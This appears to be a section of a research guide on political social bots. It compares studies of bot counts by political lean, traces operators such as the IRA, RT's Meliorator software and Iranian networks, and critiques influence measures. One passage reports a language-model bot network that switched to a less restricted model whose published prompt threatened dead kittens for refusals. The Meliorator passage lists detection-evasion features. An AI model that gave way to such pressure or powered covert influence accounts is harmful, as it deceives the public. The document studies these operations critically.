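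The Pew Research Center found almost no difference between the sides when it studied links instead of accounts. Its report *Bots in the Twittersphere* (Wojcik, Messing and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1.2 million English-language tweets from summer 2017 that linked to popular websites. The researchers identified suspected bots with Botometer, using a cut-off based on their own tests.

The researchers then selected 358 news sites that covered politics for a mainly American audience. They measured each site's lean by looking at which sites the same people tended to share, using only accounts classed as human. A site counted as liberal if its links came mostly from people who also shared other sites popular with liberals.

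Suspected bots posted 41 percent of the links to sites with liberal audiences and 44 percent of the links to sites with conservative audiences, a difference that was not statistically significant. They posted between 57 and 66 percent of the links to sites with mixed or centrist audiences.

This is compatible with the election studies, because Pew measured links to popular sites rather than campaigning. A bot that automatically posts every headline from a newspaper is not necessarily campaigning for anyone, and such bots probably explain part of the high figure for centrist sites. Political bots that retweeted slogans without links, or linked to obscure websites, would not have affected Pew's results. Pew also studied a period without a national election.

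The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 percent of all links to popular news sites, while the 500 most active people posted 6 percent. A comparison of left and right based on links could therefore change considerably if a few of those bots linked to different sites.

### Britain and France

Howard and Kollanyi found a prolific automated account in each camp of the June 2016 Brexit referendum, but that does not establish which camp had more bots. *Brexit and bots* (Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco, 2022) covers the Brexit debate during the 2019 general election, so its results are not a count of bots in the referendum.

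*Junk News and Bots during the French Presidential Election* (Howard, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2017) examined about 842,000 tweets from 13 to 19 March 2017, more than a month before the first round, and counted the highly automated accounts that used each candidate's hashtags. The counts were nearly equal, ranging from 93 accounts for Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left to 106 for the centrist Emmanuel Macron.

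Highly automated accounts sent 23,846 tweets with Macron's hashtags but only 1,410 with Mélenchon's. They sent 11,395 with hashtags for the Socialist Benoît Hamon, 7,991 for Marine Le Pen of the far right, and 5,955 for the conservative François Fillon. Hamon had the highest share of automated tweets, at 11.4 percent of all tweets that used his hashtags, compared with 8.9 percent for Macron and 5.7 percent for Le Pen.

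The five account totals probably include many of the same accounts several times, so adding them up would exaggerate the number of bots. The 93 accounts in Mélenchon's total averaged only about 15 tweets with his hashtags during the week. The Oxford project usually required 350 tweets in a week to count an account as a bot, so these accounts must have qualified mainly by tweeting about other candidates.

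Howard and colleagues also warn that they could not tell whether the accounts were supporting or attacking a candidate, because they did not analyse what the tweets said. In the list of hashtags used for collection, Fillon's name appears twice as "Fillion". If the search itself contained this mistake, it would have missed some of the tweets about him.

### Spain's election of November 2019

Pastor-Galindo, Zago and colleagues (2020), in *Spotting political social bots in Twitter*, collected 5.8 million tweets from 783,185 accounts in the five weeks before Spain's general election and the day after it. They reported that 40,098 of the accounts (about 5 percent) were bots, which had sent 178,502 of the tweets (about 3 percent).

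The researchers chose the 5 percent figure rather than measuring it. They ranked the accounts by Botometer score and classed the top 5 percent as bots, which put the cut-off at 0.69. The same method would give about 5 percent in any election, whatever the true share was. The researchers described the choice as cautious and presented the result alongside estimates from earlier studies, but the figures aren't comparable.

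To find each bot's party, the researchers used a program that scored the tone of its tweets about the five main parties. They trained several classifiers on the tweets of 1,000 politicians, 200 from each party, and the classifiers assigned between 93 and 96 percent of the politicians to the right party. The researchers could try to classify only the 20,364 bots that had sent a tweet mentioning exactly one party.

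Of those 20,364 bots, the researchers matched 38 percent to one party, 23 percent to two and 39 percent to more. They concluded that most bots did not support just one party, but the figures could equally be the result of uncertain classification. If the classifiers gave a bot a 50 percent chance of supporting the Socialists and a 45 percent chance of supporting the left-wing Unidas Podemos, the method assigned it to both.

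The classifications are probably uncertain because the bots had sent an average of only about five relevant tweets each, and politicians presumably express their loyalties more plainly than most accounts do. Pastor-Galindo, Zago and colleagues (2020), in *Twitter social bots*, a companion paper on the data, also acknowledge that the program for scoring tone in Spanish did not perform as well as they wanted.

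The study nevertheless found bots matched to all five parties. More than 500 of those matched to the far-right party Vox first used one of the tracked hashtags on the day its leader, Santiago Abascal, was on a popular television show. This may have been a coordinated launch, but three of the tracked hashtags were about his appearance, so existing accounts that joined the discussion that evening would also have looked new.

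### Followers that European politicians lost

In July 2018, Twitter removed millions of bots, which let researchers compare how many bots followed different politicians without running a detector. *Fake It 'Til You Make It* (2020), by Bruno Castanho Silva and Sven-Oliver Proksch, used data on members of every national parliament in the European Union. Politicians could not influence when Twitter removed the bots or how it chose them, so a sudden drop in a politician's followers at that time indicates how many of them had been bots.

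The losses were concentrated among radical right politicians, especially those who spoke strongly against the European Union. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on Botometer, a posting threshold or a list of hashtags. The politicians' parties were also known, so the researchers did not have to guess anyone's lean from retweets.

The result depends on Twitter's judgement of which accounts were bots. If Twitter was better at finding bots that followed the radical right than other bots, the losses would exaggerate the difference. Politicians with bot followers did not necessarily buy them. Bots also follow popular accounts to look more human, and an opponent could buy fake followers to embarrass a politician.

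In 2022, Castanho Silva and Proksch corrected their article's description of the models they had run. The models used random effects for party and country, not fixed effects as the article had stated. Fixed effects estimate a separate baseline for each party and country, while random effects assume that the baselines vary around a common average.

The study supports the claim that the radical right had more bot followers in Europe. It can't be used to estimate how many bots tweeted during an election, because a follower may never post. It also compares the radical right with other party families, not the left with the right as a whole.

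### Elections since 2023

Repeating the older studies for the 2024 American presidential election or the November 2026 midterms would be difficult without free data from X. The Oxford method needs a large stream of posts, label propagation needs a record of who reposted whom, and Botometer X's archived scores don't cover newer accounts.

Some recent studies compare the two sides without testing whether accounts were automated. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* examined which videos the platform recommended, and Chuai and colleagues compared accounts with false American locations to those with accurate ones.

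The ratios from 2016 and 2018 are a poor guide to these later elections. They depended partly on how many supporters each side had on Twitter, so a change in who uses the platform would alter them even if no operator added or removed bots. For the same reason, a ratio measured on X does not apply to TikTok or Facebook.

The table covers American, French and Spanish elections from 2016 to 2019, the Pew study, and the removal of bots in 2018. The counts are of likely bots or highly automated accounts.

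| Election or period | Detection rule | Lean rule | Count by accounts | Count by posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016, Kollanyi and colleagues | At least 50 posts a day with tracked hashtags | Hashtags in each tweet | 4,160 in total, not divided by side | About 2.4 million pro-Trump, 0.5 million pro-Clinton |
| US 2016, Bessi and Ferrara | Bot score above 0.5, among the 50,000 most active accounts | Each account's most-used hashtags | 1,867 for Trump, 590 for Clinton | 2.3 million from all 7,183 likely bots |
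| US 2016, retweeters of Russian trolls in election tweets, Badawy and colleagues | Bot score above 0.5 | News links and retweets | 2,018 conservative, 75 liberal | 955,583 conservative, 18,749 liberal |
| US 2016, retweeters of Russian trolls on all subjects, Badawy and colleagues | Bot score above 0.5, in a random sample | News links and retweets | 4,896 conservative, 3,528 liberal | 181,604 conservative, 26,233 liberal |
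| France 2017, Howard and colleagues | High-frequency posting | Candidate's hashtags, for or against | 93 to 106 per candidate, probably overlapping | Macron 23,846; Hamon 11,395; Le Pen 7,991; Fillon 5,955; Mélenchon 1,410 |
| US, summer 2017, Wojcik and colleagues | Botometer with Pew's own cut-off | Human audience of the linked site | Not divided by side | Bots' share of links: 41% to liberal sites, 44% to conservative sites |
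| EU parliaments, July 2018, *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* | Removal by Twitter | Party of the politician followed | Follower losses concentrated among the radical right | Not measured |
| US midterms 2018, Luceri and colleagues | Bot score above 0.3 | News links and retweets | 82,118 liberal, 49,488 conservative | 288,659 liberal, 364,727 conservative |
| Spain 2019, Pastor-Galindo and colleagues | Top 5% of bot scores | Tone of tweets about each party | 40,098 in total, about 7,700 matched to one party | 178,502 in total |

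## Finding out who runs the accounts

Twitter gave researchers an account's posts, its profile and the name of the app that sent each tweet, but not its email address, phone number, login IP addresses or payment records. Operators can write anything in a profile, so a bot's stated home town does not help identify them.

Bessi and Ferrara wrote that they could not determine who ran the bots they found in the 2016 campaign. Badawy and colleagues knew of only a handful of earlier operations that anyone had linked to a specific actor. They explained that any government or organisation with enough resources could secretly set up hundreds of accounts.

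Several people may also be behind one account. For example, a client may pay a firm that employs a programmer to build the bots. Evidence that identifies the programmer may not identify the client.

### Platform records and the Internet Research Agency

Twitter held login and registration records. In autumn 2017 it linked 2,752 accounts to the IRA, and Congress published the list. In February 2018 US prosecutors charged the IRA, two companies that funded it and 13 Russians with conspiring to interfere in American politics.

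According to the indictment, the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded the IRA through his companies, and by July 2016 more than 80 of its employees were working on the American project. They wrote in day and night shifts timed to American hours, bought space on servers in the United States to hide their location, and used the stolen identities of real Americans.

People ran these accounts, but software did a lot of the posting. Twitter told the Senate in October 2017 that more than 47 percent of the accounts' tweets around the election were automated, so the phrase "Russian bots" was about half right. A rule based on posting rates would probably have missed most of the accounts. In Badawy and colleagues' data, 1,032 of them wrote 538,166 original tweets in 2016. That is an average of 1.4 a day each, far below 50, although it excludes retweets.

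The employees posed as both conservatives and liberals. Badawy and colleagues found that the conservative accounts focused on refugees, terrorism and Islam. The employees presented one account, @TEN_GOP, as belonging to Tennessee Republicans, and it gained more than 100,000 followers. The indictment also quoted the Instagram account "Woke Blacks", which they used to argue that Black Americans would be better off not voting than voting for Clinton. Staff had internal instructions to criticise Clinton and other candidates but to support Trump and Bernie Sanders.

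The evidence that the IRA ran this operation is very strong. Twitter's records and the employees' messages pointed to the same company, and in 2023 Prigozhin said that he had founded and managed it. The case never went to trial, because prosecutors could not bring the individual defendants to court and dropped the charges against Prigozhin's two companies in 2020. The evidence that any single account on the list belonged to the IRA is weaker, since outsiders could not see how Twitter had made the link.

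### Court documents and the 2024 bot farm

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. X had already suspended many of the accounts and then suspended the rest. An FBI agent's sworn statement in support of the search described how investigators had traced the operator. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* sets out the steps:

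1. An unnamed US agency told the FBI that executives at RT, the Russian state news organisation, had approved a bot farm and that two RT employees had developed it.
2. X gave the FBI the email addresses behind the suspected accounts. Many used unfamiliar domains.
3. An Arizona company had sold the domains. Its records led to an invented person who used a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's real internet address, in Lithuania.
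4. Somebody had created a Google account associated with the domains from an internet address in Russia.
5. That account listed a recovery email address, which listed another. The last address, which dated from December 2015, had a phone number belonging to one of the two RT employees.

None of this was visible on X. A researcher with every post from all 968 accounts could not have got past step 1.

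The phone number is good evidence against one RT employee, but the Justice Department also alleges that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a "private intelligence organization" in early 2023 with the Kremlin's approval and money. It says the members included RT staff and had access to the bot farm. According to Talking Points Memo, the allegation that the Kremlin approved the organisation comes from a tip by the unnamed agency, whose evidence for it is not public.

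A judge needs only probable cause to approve a search, a much lower standard than proof at a trial. The Justice Department did not name the Russians publicly, and nobody has contested the allegations in court. Readers can therefore reasonably be nearly certain that somebody at RT was involved, and somewhat less certain about who gave the orders.

### What the bot farm's software revealed

The FBI and its Canadian and Dutch partners also analysed Meliorator, the program behind the accounts. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) describes how it worked. An operator chose a few settings for a false identity, or "soul", and the program filled in the rest, including a location, a biography and a political ideology. The operator could then use a tab called "thoughts" to make one soul or a group of them post, like, repost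 or comment.

Meliorator produced three kinds of account. The first had complete profiles with AI-generated photos and did most of the posting. The second had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The third, which was the most convincing, used information gathered from the web, built up a following and repeated disinformation from other accounts.

The program also had several ways to avoid detection. It gave each account an internet address that matched its supposed location. When X emailed a verification code, the program read the email and entered the code itself. But it also made every account send X the same browser description. X, unlike outside researchers, could check for this.

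Code like this shows exactly which actions the software could perform, while bot scores can only estimate whether an account is automated. It can also reveal plans. Meliorator worked only on X as of June 2024, but its files mentioned Facebook and Instagram. The code alone does not identify who used it, because somebody could have stolen or bought a copy. But the developers hosted Meliorator on mlrtr.com, one of the two domains the FBI traced, which connects the software to the RT employee.

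### Technical traces and an unusual phrase

University researchers can't make a platform hand over email addresses, but they can sometimes match accounts to an operator that somebody else has already identified. In *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (2024), Linvill and Warren of Clemson University studied more than 80 X accounts that posed as British people, mostly women and many of them Scottish. The accounts supported Scottish independence and attacked Conservative politicians. The researchers concluded that the accounts were run for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

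Their main evidence was a story about a US naval base at Souda Bay in Crete. It appeared on 16 November 2023 on notourwar.com, which shared an internet address with three sites that Microsoft had attributed to Iran. Three days later, the "British" accounts began promoting the story with hashtags that nobody else used, and 35 of them eventually posted about it. On 20 November, the same text appeared on IUVM Press. The US government had seized IUVM's earlier domains in 2020, saying that the IRGC or people working for it had used them.

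The following summer, the accounts attacked Israeli athletes with the phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood". An IUVM site had used it shortly before, and Linvill and Warren found it almost nowhere else.

A group of fake British accounts is much less likely to match the same Iranian outlet twice by accident than once. Each match alone could be innocent, since unrelated websites can share a server and a British activist could have copied the phrase. The conclusion depends on Microsoft and the US government having identified the websites correctly. Linvill and Warren note that the accounts' support for Palestinians fits Iran's aims, but this is weak evidence because many real British people support them too.

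Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than shared servers or wording. In *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*, researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, looked for Bluesky accounts that resembled earlier Iranian ones. The signs included bot-like posting, links to certain Iranian websites and rapid changes of subject. The researchers acknowledged that these signs "do not establish definitive Iranian attribution". A real person who opposed the war with Iran and posted all day could show several of them.

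### Interviews with people who built and used bots

Some operators will talk if researchers ask them. *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (Woolley and Guilbeault, 2017) draws on Woolley's interviews and fieldwork during the 2016 election, when he volunteered for campaigns and attended rallies and digital strategy events. Trump's headquarters turned the fieldworkers away twice.

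"Jane", who worked for the Republican National Committee, gave the most direct statement. When the researchers asked whether campaigns used bots, she replied, "Yes, absolutely." She called them a common tactic in presidential and lower-level campaigns, and pointed out that they were legal. She also considered them a waste of money, since "likes and retweets don't equal votes".

Many operators had no official role. Woolley calls them "digital constituents", citizens who used bots to support a candidate or attack an opponent. He also met retired programmers who had found ways to manipulate Twitter's trending topics, and amateur journalists who used bots to draw readers to their articles. One builder told the researchers to imagine what a single person could do with a thousand automated profiles.

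People's descriptions of their own bots are strong evidence, particularly when they can show that they control the accounts. Second-hand descriptions are weaker. Jane is a credible witness that Republican campaigns used bots, but she didn't identify the accounts. Campaign workers also have reasons to exaggerate their skills or deny embarrassing tactics, and Woolley and Guilbeault found that their stories often conflicted.

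Interviews also can't show how many bots each kind of operator ran. Woolley and Guilbeault wrote that bots built by citizens "probably" spread the most propaganda in 2016, which may be true, but nobody had divided the bots by operator. They also reported that Republicans made particular use of bots. The informants they quote on campaign tactics, including Jane, mostly worked on the Republican or conservative side, so the interviews are a poor basis for comparing the parties.

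One of their cases shows that even a detailed list of accounts can reveal little about who runs them. In April 2016 the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini published the names of nearly 500 apparent bots. They were urging people who had received recorded phone calls from Ted Cruz, Trump's rival, to report him to the US communications regulator. Ruffini counted nearly 2 million tweets from the accounts in a month, or roughly 130 a day each. About 400,000 of these concerned Trump, and nearly 15,000 were retweets of his social media director.

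The bots may well have belonged to a business that sold tweets to anyone, rather than to Trump's campaign. Four-fifths of their tweets were about something else, many of the accounts also posted advertisements, and one advertised fake followers. If such a business ran them, the customer could have been the campaign, an enthusiastic supporter or somebody else. Many of the accounts vanished or fell silent soon after Ruffini published his list, and Woolley and Guilbeault did not identify the operator.

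### A network with no known operator

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a network of at least 686 X accounts that used language models to reply to posts. The accounts posted more than 130,000 times in the months before the 2024 American election. They supported Trump, attacked four Democratic senators and endorsed a voter identification law in North Carolina.

Posts containing parts of the bots' instructions showed that the accounts were automated. In May 2024 one bot's message to Senator Sherrod Brown identified it as a language model trained by OpenAI. The next month the network switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. Some of Dolphin's replies included notes explaining that they took a right-wing perspective or avoided mentioning Israel, as the instructions required. Others mentioned saving kittens, a reference to instructions that Dolphin's creator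 had published on his blog. Those instructions warned the model that a kitten would die each time it refused a request.

The leaks proved that language models wrote the replies and revealed some of what the operator wanted, but not who the operator was, because anyone could have copied the instructions from the blog. The switch from an OpenAI model to Dolphin may also have removed the best source of evidence, since OpenAI keeps records of its customers, while an operator can run Dolphin on a private computer.

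Linvill and Warren thought the network was too large and too carefully designed to be one enthusiast's hobby. They also doubted that a foreign state ran it, given the candidates and issues it targeted. They concluded that a domestic campaign was "possible, if not likely".

The doubt that a foreign state ran the network seems justified. The network took sides in Republican primaries for an Ohio Senate seat and an Arizona House seat, and it is hard to see why a foreign government would care about a single House nomination. The argument against a hobbyist is weaker because language models have made it much easier for one person to run hundreds of accounts. A marketing firm with several clients would also fit the evidence. Linvill and Warren interpret the network's many posts about sport as camouflage, but at least one of those posts praised a deal on hockey tickets, which could have been advertising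 for a client. Their report contains no evidence connecting the network to the candidates it supported.

### The countries that X displays

In November 2025, X began showing accounts' countries, and users soon noticed that several popular pro-Trump accounts were listed in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh. X warned that travel could affect the listed country, and a VPN can make an account appear to be elsewhere. X also briefly showed where each account had been created, but removed this information because it was wrong for some older accounts.

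As with bot detection, even a low error rate matters when most accounts are honest. Suppose 100,000 accounts claim to be American and 1,000 of them operate from abroad. If X correctly placed 90 percent of those 1,000 abroad but also wrongly placed 2 percent of the real Americans there, it would show 900 impostors and 1,980 Americans as foreign. Fewer than a third of the accounts shown as foreign would be run from abroad.

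The display also catches careless operators more easily than skilled ones. Meliorator gave each bot an internet address in its supposed country, so X might well have displayed bots posing as Americans as being in the United States. The IRA's use of American servers could have had the same effect.

Correctly identifying an account's country does not establish whether software runs it or who the operator works for. A person in Nigeria may be working for a foreign government, for an American client or for advertising money. Woolley and Guilbeault cite a finding that many accounts spreading the 2016 "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory about Clinton's campaign appeared to be in Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Vietnam. Those locations alone are little reason to conclude that the three countries' governments were behind it.

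### What OpenAI can see

The company behind a language model can see what its users ask for, including material they never publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and the Iranian one invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. Neither relied mainly on bots, though the Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

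Antoniuk (2026) reported OpenAI's findings in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, an article for The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Russian operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. They used VPNs because OpenAI blocks access from Russia. OpenAI saw signs of a connection to an organisation called Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not attribute the campaign to a specific group.

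The Russian operators made the mistake of having ChatGPT write reports to their superiors. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), these reports described the fake research centre and a scheme to trick Peruvian schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. At least one such event took place, but OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had not caused. Internal reports are therefore excellent evidence of operators' aims but unreliable about what they achieved.

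OpenAI was less sure who organised the Iranian operation. It looked like the work of a commercial firm, but OpenAI could not identify the firm, and any client is also unknown. In both cases the evidence supports fairly high confidence about the country, less about the organisation, and little about who ultimately paid.

Outsiders mostly have to trust these disclosures, since OpenAI does not publish its users' login records. The disclosures are easier to trust when another company with separate records reports similar findings. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts "likely originating from China" that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices. X later announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm campaigning against data centres. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, the disinformation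 researcher Renée DiResta thinks the two companies found at least partly the same network.

### Why an account's lean does not identify its operator

Whoever benefits from a bot's posts may not be the one running it, because an account's politics can be invented. The Meliorator program filled in a bot's political ideology, among other details, to make its false identity believable. The IRA gave its employees liberal and conservative characters to play. In both cases, even an accurate label of an account's political lean would have described the invented character without showing who ran the account.

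The fake Scottish accounts show even more clearly that political lean can mislead a researcher about who runs an account. Their posts were left-leaning and supported Scottish independence, so a researcher who reasoned from lean would have suspected Scottish activists. Clemson later found more accounts of this kind. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) linked at least 62 accounts to the IRGC, some claiming to be in Texas or California and others in Scotland, England or Ireland. Euronews (2026) reports that the Scottish and Irish accounts gained followers by posting about local politics before they switched to pro-Iranian messages. A researcher who inferred the operator from the posts would have reached different answers before and after the switch, even though the operator had not changed.

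The opposite mistake is to treat a domestic opinion as foreign because a foreign government promotes it. The opposition to data centres was mostly American, though the operator of the accounts promoting it may have been Chinese. DiResta points out that many Americans worried about data centres and electricity prices before any Chinese accounts joined in. When Darren Linvill looked for the bot farm that X had announced, he found at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

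Bots that favour a candidate are also weak evidence that the candidate is behind them. In 2023 the Israeli company Cyabra found a large network of bots on Twitter that praised Trump and attacked Nikki Haley, one of his Republican rivals. The bots also promoted another rival, Ron DeSantis, as a good running mate for Trump. Fortune (2023) reported that nobody knew who had created the network. Trump's campaign, an independent supporter, a foreign government or a firm working for any of them could have written the same posts.

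## Measuring how far bot posts spread among people

A bot can post thousands of times without anybody noticing, so researchers check whether people passed its messages on. They count retweets and replies, trace how far posts travelled, or locate the bots in the network of accounts. Researchers call all of these "influence", although they measure different things.

| Measure | What researchers count | What it can show |
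|---|---|---|
| Human retweets of bots | Bots' posts that people shared | People saw the posts and passed them on |
| Human replies to bots | Answers that people wrote to bots | People noticed the posts, whether or not they agreed |
| Cascade size | Accounts in an unbroken chain of retweets from one tweet | How far a post travelled |
| Centrality | An account's links, or how often it lies on the shortest route between other accounts | How well placed the account was to spread posts |
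| k-core | Accounts that each have at least *k* links to others in the same group | Whether the account belonged to a tightly connected part of the network |

Retweets and replies by people are the most direct evidence that bot posts reached them, because a person had to act on the post. None of the measures counts people who read a post and did nothing.

### Retweets and replies

In their study of the 2016 campaign, Bessi and Ferrara found that people retweeted likely bots about as much as they retweeted other people. But people replied to other people roughly ten times as much as to bots, and the bots mostly replied to one another. Bessi and Ferrara suggested that simple bots could not write anything interesting enough to start a conversation.

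It isn't clear whether they adjusted for the number of tweets each group posted. The accounts they classed as human had posted 10.3 million tweets, more than four times as many as the likely bots. If they compared raw totals, part of the gap in replies is due to the smaller number of bot tweets, and equal retweet totals would mean that bot tweets got considerably more retweets on average than human ones.

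Luceri and colleagues defined four measures for the 2018 midterms:

retweet pervasiveness = human retweets of bots ÷ all human retweets

reply rate = human replies to bots ÷ all human replies

human-to-bot rate = human retweets of bots and replies to them ÷ all human tweets, retweets and replies

tweet success rate = bot tweets that at least one person retweeted ÷ all bot tweets

They calculated each measure separately for the two sides, comparing liberal people with liberal bots and conservative people with conservative bots:

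| Measure | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Retweet pervasiveness | 14.1% | 25.6% |
| Reply rate | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| Human-to-bot rate | 12.3% | 23.2% |
| Tweet success rate | 35.3% | 35.0% |

Luceri and colleagues concluded that conservative bots were much more effective than liberal ones. But the first three measures rise automatically when bots post more, and bots had sent 43 percent of the tweets from conservative accounts, compared with 23 percent of those from liberal accounts. If people had retweeted posts from their own side at random, bots would have received 43 percent of conservatives' retweets and 23 percent of liberals'. The actual shares were about 60 percent of those figures on both sides.

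This comparison is rough because the tweet totals include retweets and replies. Still, both it and the nearly equal tweet success rates suggest that conservatives retweeted bots more often mainly because there were more bot tweets to retweet. The difference in replies is harder to explain by the number of bot tweets, because conservatives replied to their side's bots almost twice as often per bot tweet as liberals did to theirs.

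Detection errors could also have widened the gap, because retweets of people wrongly flagged as bots counted as retweets of bots.

Counting retweets can also understate bots' role in spreading posts. If a bot retweets a senator and one of the bot's followers then retweets the same post, Twitter records both as retweets of the senator, so the data don't show that the bot helped pass the post on.

### Tracing cascades through the 2016 debate

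Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *#DEBATENIGHT*, tried to recover this hidden step. They collected 6.5 million tweets from 1.5 million users during the two hours around the first Trump–Clinton debate. For each retweet, they estimated which earlier account in the cascade the user had probably got it from. The probability that retweet *j* came from account *i* was:

pᵢⱼ = mᵢ e^(−r(tⱼ − tᵢ)) ÷ Σₖ mₖ e^(−r(tⱼ − tₖ))

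Here *m* is an account's number of followers, *t* is the time of its post, and *r* sets how quickly a post's chance of being the source falls as it ages. The sum in the denominator covers every earlier post in the cascade. An account is more likely to be the source if it has more followers or posted more recently.

Suppose A posts a tweet, then B and C retweet it in that order, all within a few seconds. A has 900 followers and B has 100, so C probably got the tweet from A (probability 0.9) rather than B (0.1). The method squares these probabilities to assign credit. A gets 1 for reaching B, 0.81 for reaching C directly and 0.01 for reaching C through B, or 1.82 in total. B gets 0.01. If B had 900 followers and A had 100, B would get 0.81 for the same retweet. An account's influence score is the average credit for its tweets.

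By this measure, the average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human. This is partly because the formula uses follower counts, and the average bot had ten times as many followers as the average human. A few bots with very large followings raised that average. Rizoiu and colleagues wrote that most bots "are simply ignored", and the median bot had fewer followers (190) than the median human (253).

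Some of those accounts may not have been bots in the usual sense. Rizoiu and colleagues warned that the detector often flags organisations' accounts as bots, though teams of people run them. They also compared accounts that had bot scores above 0.6 to those that scored 0.2 or below, which left out about 60 percent of users, including everyone who scored in between.

The method also counts retweets by other bots toward an account's influence. One account with no followers, which Twitter later suspended, started a cascade of 58 and ranked among the top 1 percent of users for influence. Bots retweeting one another could produce a score like that without reaching any people.

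Rizoiu and colleagues found that pro-Republican bots were on average twice as influential as pro-Democratic ones, but they compared only 250 bots on one side and 185 on the other. They did not calculate the total influence of either side's bots. Among all users, the most influential accounts were more likely to be pro-Democratic, probably because many celebrities supported Clinton.

### Bots at the centre of the network

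To find a k-core, a program removes every account with fewer than *k* links, then repeats this on the remaining accounts until each has at least *k* links to the others. Researchers treat the accounts that remain at high values of *k* as the core of the discussion.

Bessi and Ferrara reported that the share of bots rose from about 3 percent to more than 12 percent as *k* went from 10 to 100, and concluded that bots were becoming more central. But they had run their detector only on the 50,000 most active accounts, so the outer layers of the network presumably contained many untested accounts. The share of accounts classed as human also rose towards the core. Likely bots made up 14 percent of the tested accounts, so a share of just over 12 percent in the core is roughly what one would expect if bots were no more central than equally active people.

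A bot can also get into a core by retweeting its members. If links count in both directions, a bot that retweets ten members of a 10-core joins it, even if nobody retweets the bot. Luceri and colleagues found conservative bots in the most central positions in 2018, with 2.1 times as many outgoing links on average as liberal bots. An outgoing link meant that the bot had retweeted somebody. Conservative bots also posted 2.1 times as many tweets each, which may explain the whole difference in outgoing links. Conservative bots had the most incoming links too, which is better evidence of attention from other accounts.

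Woolley and Guilbeault used a stricter test on tweets from 1 to 11 November 2016. They linked two accounts only if each had retweeted the other. The largest connected group had 38,306 accounts, including 3,517 likely bots. Nearly a third of these bots were in cores where every account had at least ten such links. A bot could not enter a core just by retweeting other accounts, since they had to retweet it back, but bots could enter by retweeting each other.

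They also measured betweenness, which counts how often an account lies on the shortest route between two others. An account with high betweenness could in principle control what passes between groups. Of the 15,805 likely bots in their sample, 204 scored above the average for all users.

To see whether people were paying attention, Woolley and Guilbeault mapped every case of a human retweeting a bot. The network contained 15,904 people but only 695 bots, about 4 percent of the bots they had identified, though it may have left out some bots in small separate clusters. They write that about two people on average retweeted each of these bots, but the mean must be at least about 23, since 15,904 people retweeted 695 bots. The figure may be a median, which would again mean that a few accounts received most of the attention.

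One of the five most retweeted "bots" was @TeamTrump, the Trump campaign's official account. Woolley and Guilbeault acknowledge that the detector often classed organisations' accounts as bots, and give @BarackObama as an example. Such mistakes distort measures of influence much more than counts of bots. Suppose a researcher flags 100 accounts as bots. Ninety-nine are bots with five human retweets each, and one is a campaign's official account with 505. The list is 99 percent accurate, but the campaign's account received more than half of the 1,000 retweets attributed to bots.

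Woolley and Guilbeault also looked at how bots retweeted one another. The largest connected cluster of bots using Trump hashtags had 944 members, compared with 264 for Clinton hashtags. Only the Trump cluster was more tightly knit than random networks of the same size. This suggests more coordination among the pro-Trump accounts, but it doesn't show that people paid attention to them.

### The Catalan referendum, studied twice

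Catalonia's government held a referendum on independence from Spain on 1 October 2017. In *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) analysed nearly 4 million posts about it from almost a million users. They found that the bots were mostly at the edges of the network and targeted influential people in both camps. The bots sent supporters of independence a large amount of violent and negative content.

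The bots that attacked Chris Coons in 2010 used the same tactic. The study shows what the Catalan bots sent and to whom, but a bot can repeatedly mention a famous person without getting an answer, so the "exposure" in the paper's title is potential exposure.

Manlio De Domenico returned to the referendum in a later paper with González-Bailón, *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (2021), which examined whose posts other accounts retweeted. They studied about 630,000 users who tweeted about the referendum and about 880,000 who tweeted about France's Yellow Vest protests in late 2018. They divided the accounts into humans, unverified bots, and "media", meaning accounts that behaved like bots but had Twitter's verified badge. The media group consisted mainly of news organisations, journalists and public figures.

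González-Bailón and De Domenico shuffled the three labels at random among the accounts many times to estimate how many retweets each group would receive by chance. In both events, media accounts received far more retweets than chance would predict. Bots retweeted others more than expected by chance, but they were not retweeted significantly more. After adjusting for followers and activity, the researchers found that bots were only slightly more central than humans.

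The detector classed about four in ten accounts as bots, a share high enough to suggest that it mislabeled many people. The small difference between "bots" and "humans" may therefore be partly a difference between busy and quiet users. The gap between both groups and the verified accounts is much larger and harder to explain by detection errors.

The gap is per account, though. Media accounts were under 1 percent of users and received only a small fraction of all retweets. Unverified bots were so numerous that together they posted more and interacted with more people. The two Catalan studies are therefore compatible, because bots could send many hostile messages to prominent people while journalists and public figures remained the accounts that others were most likely to retweet.

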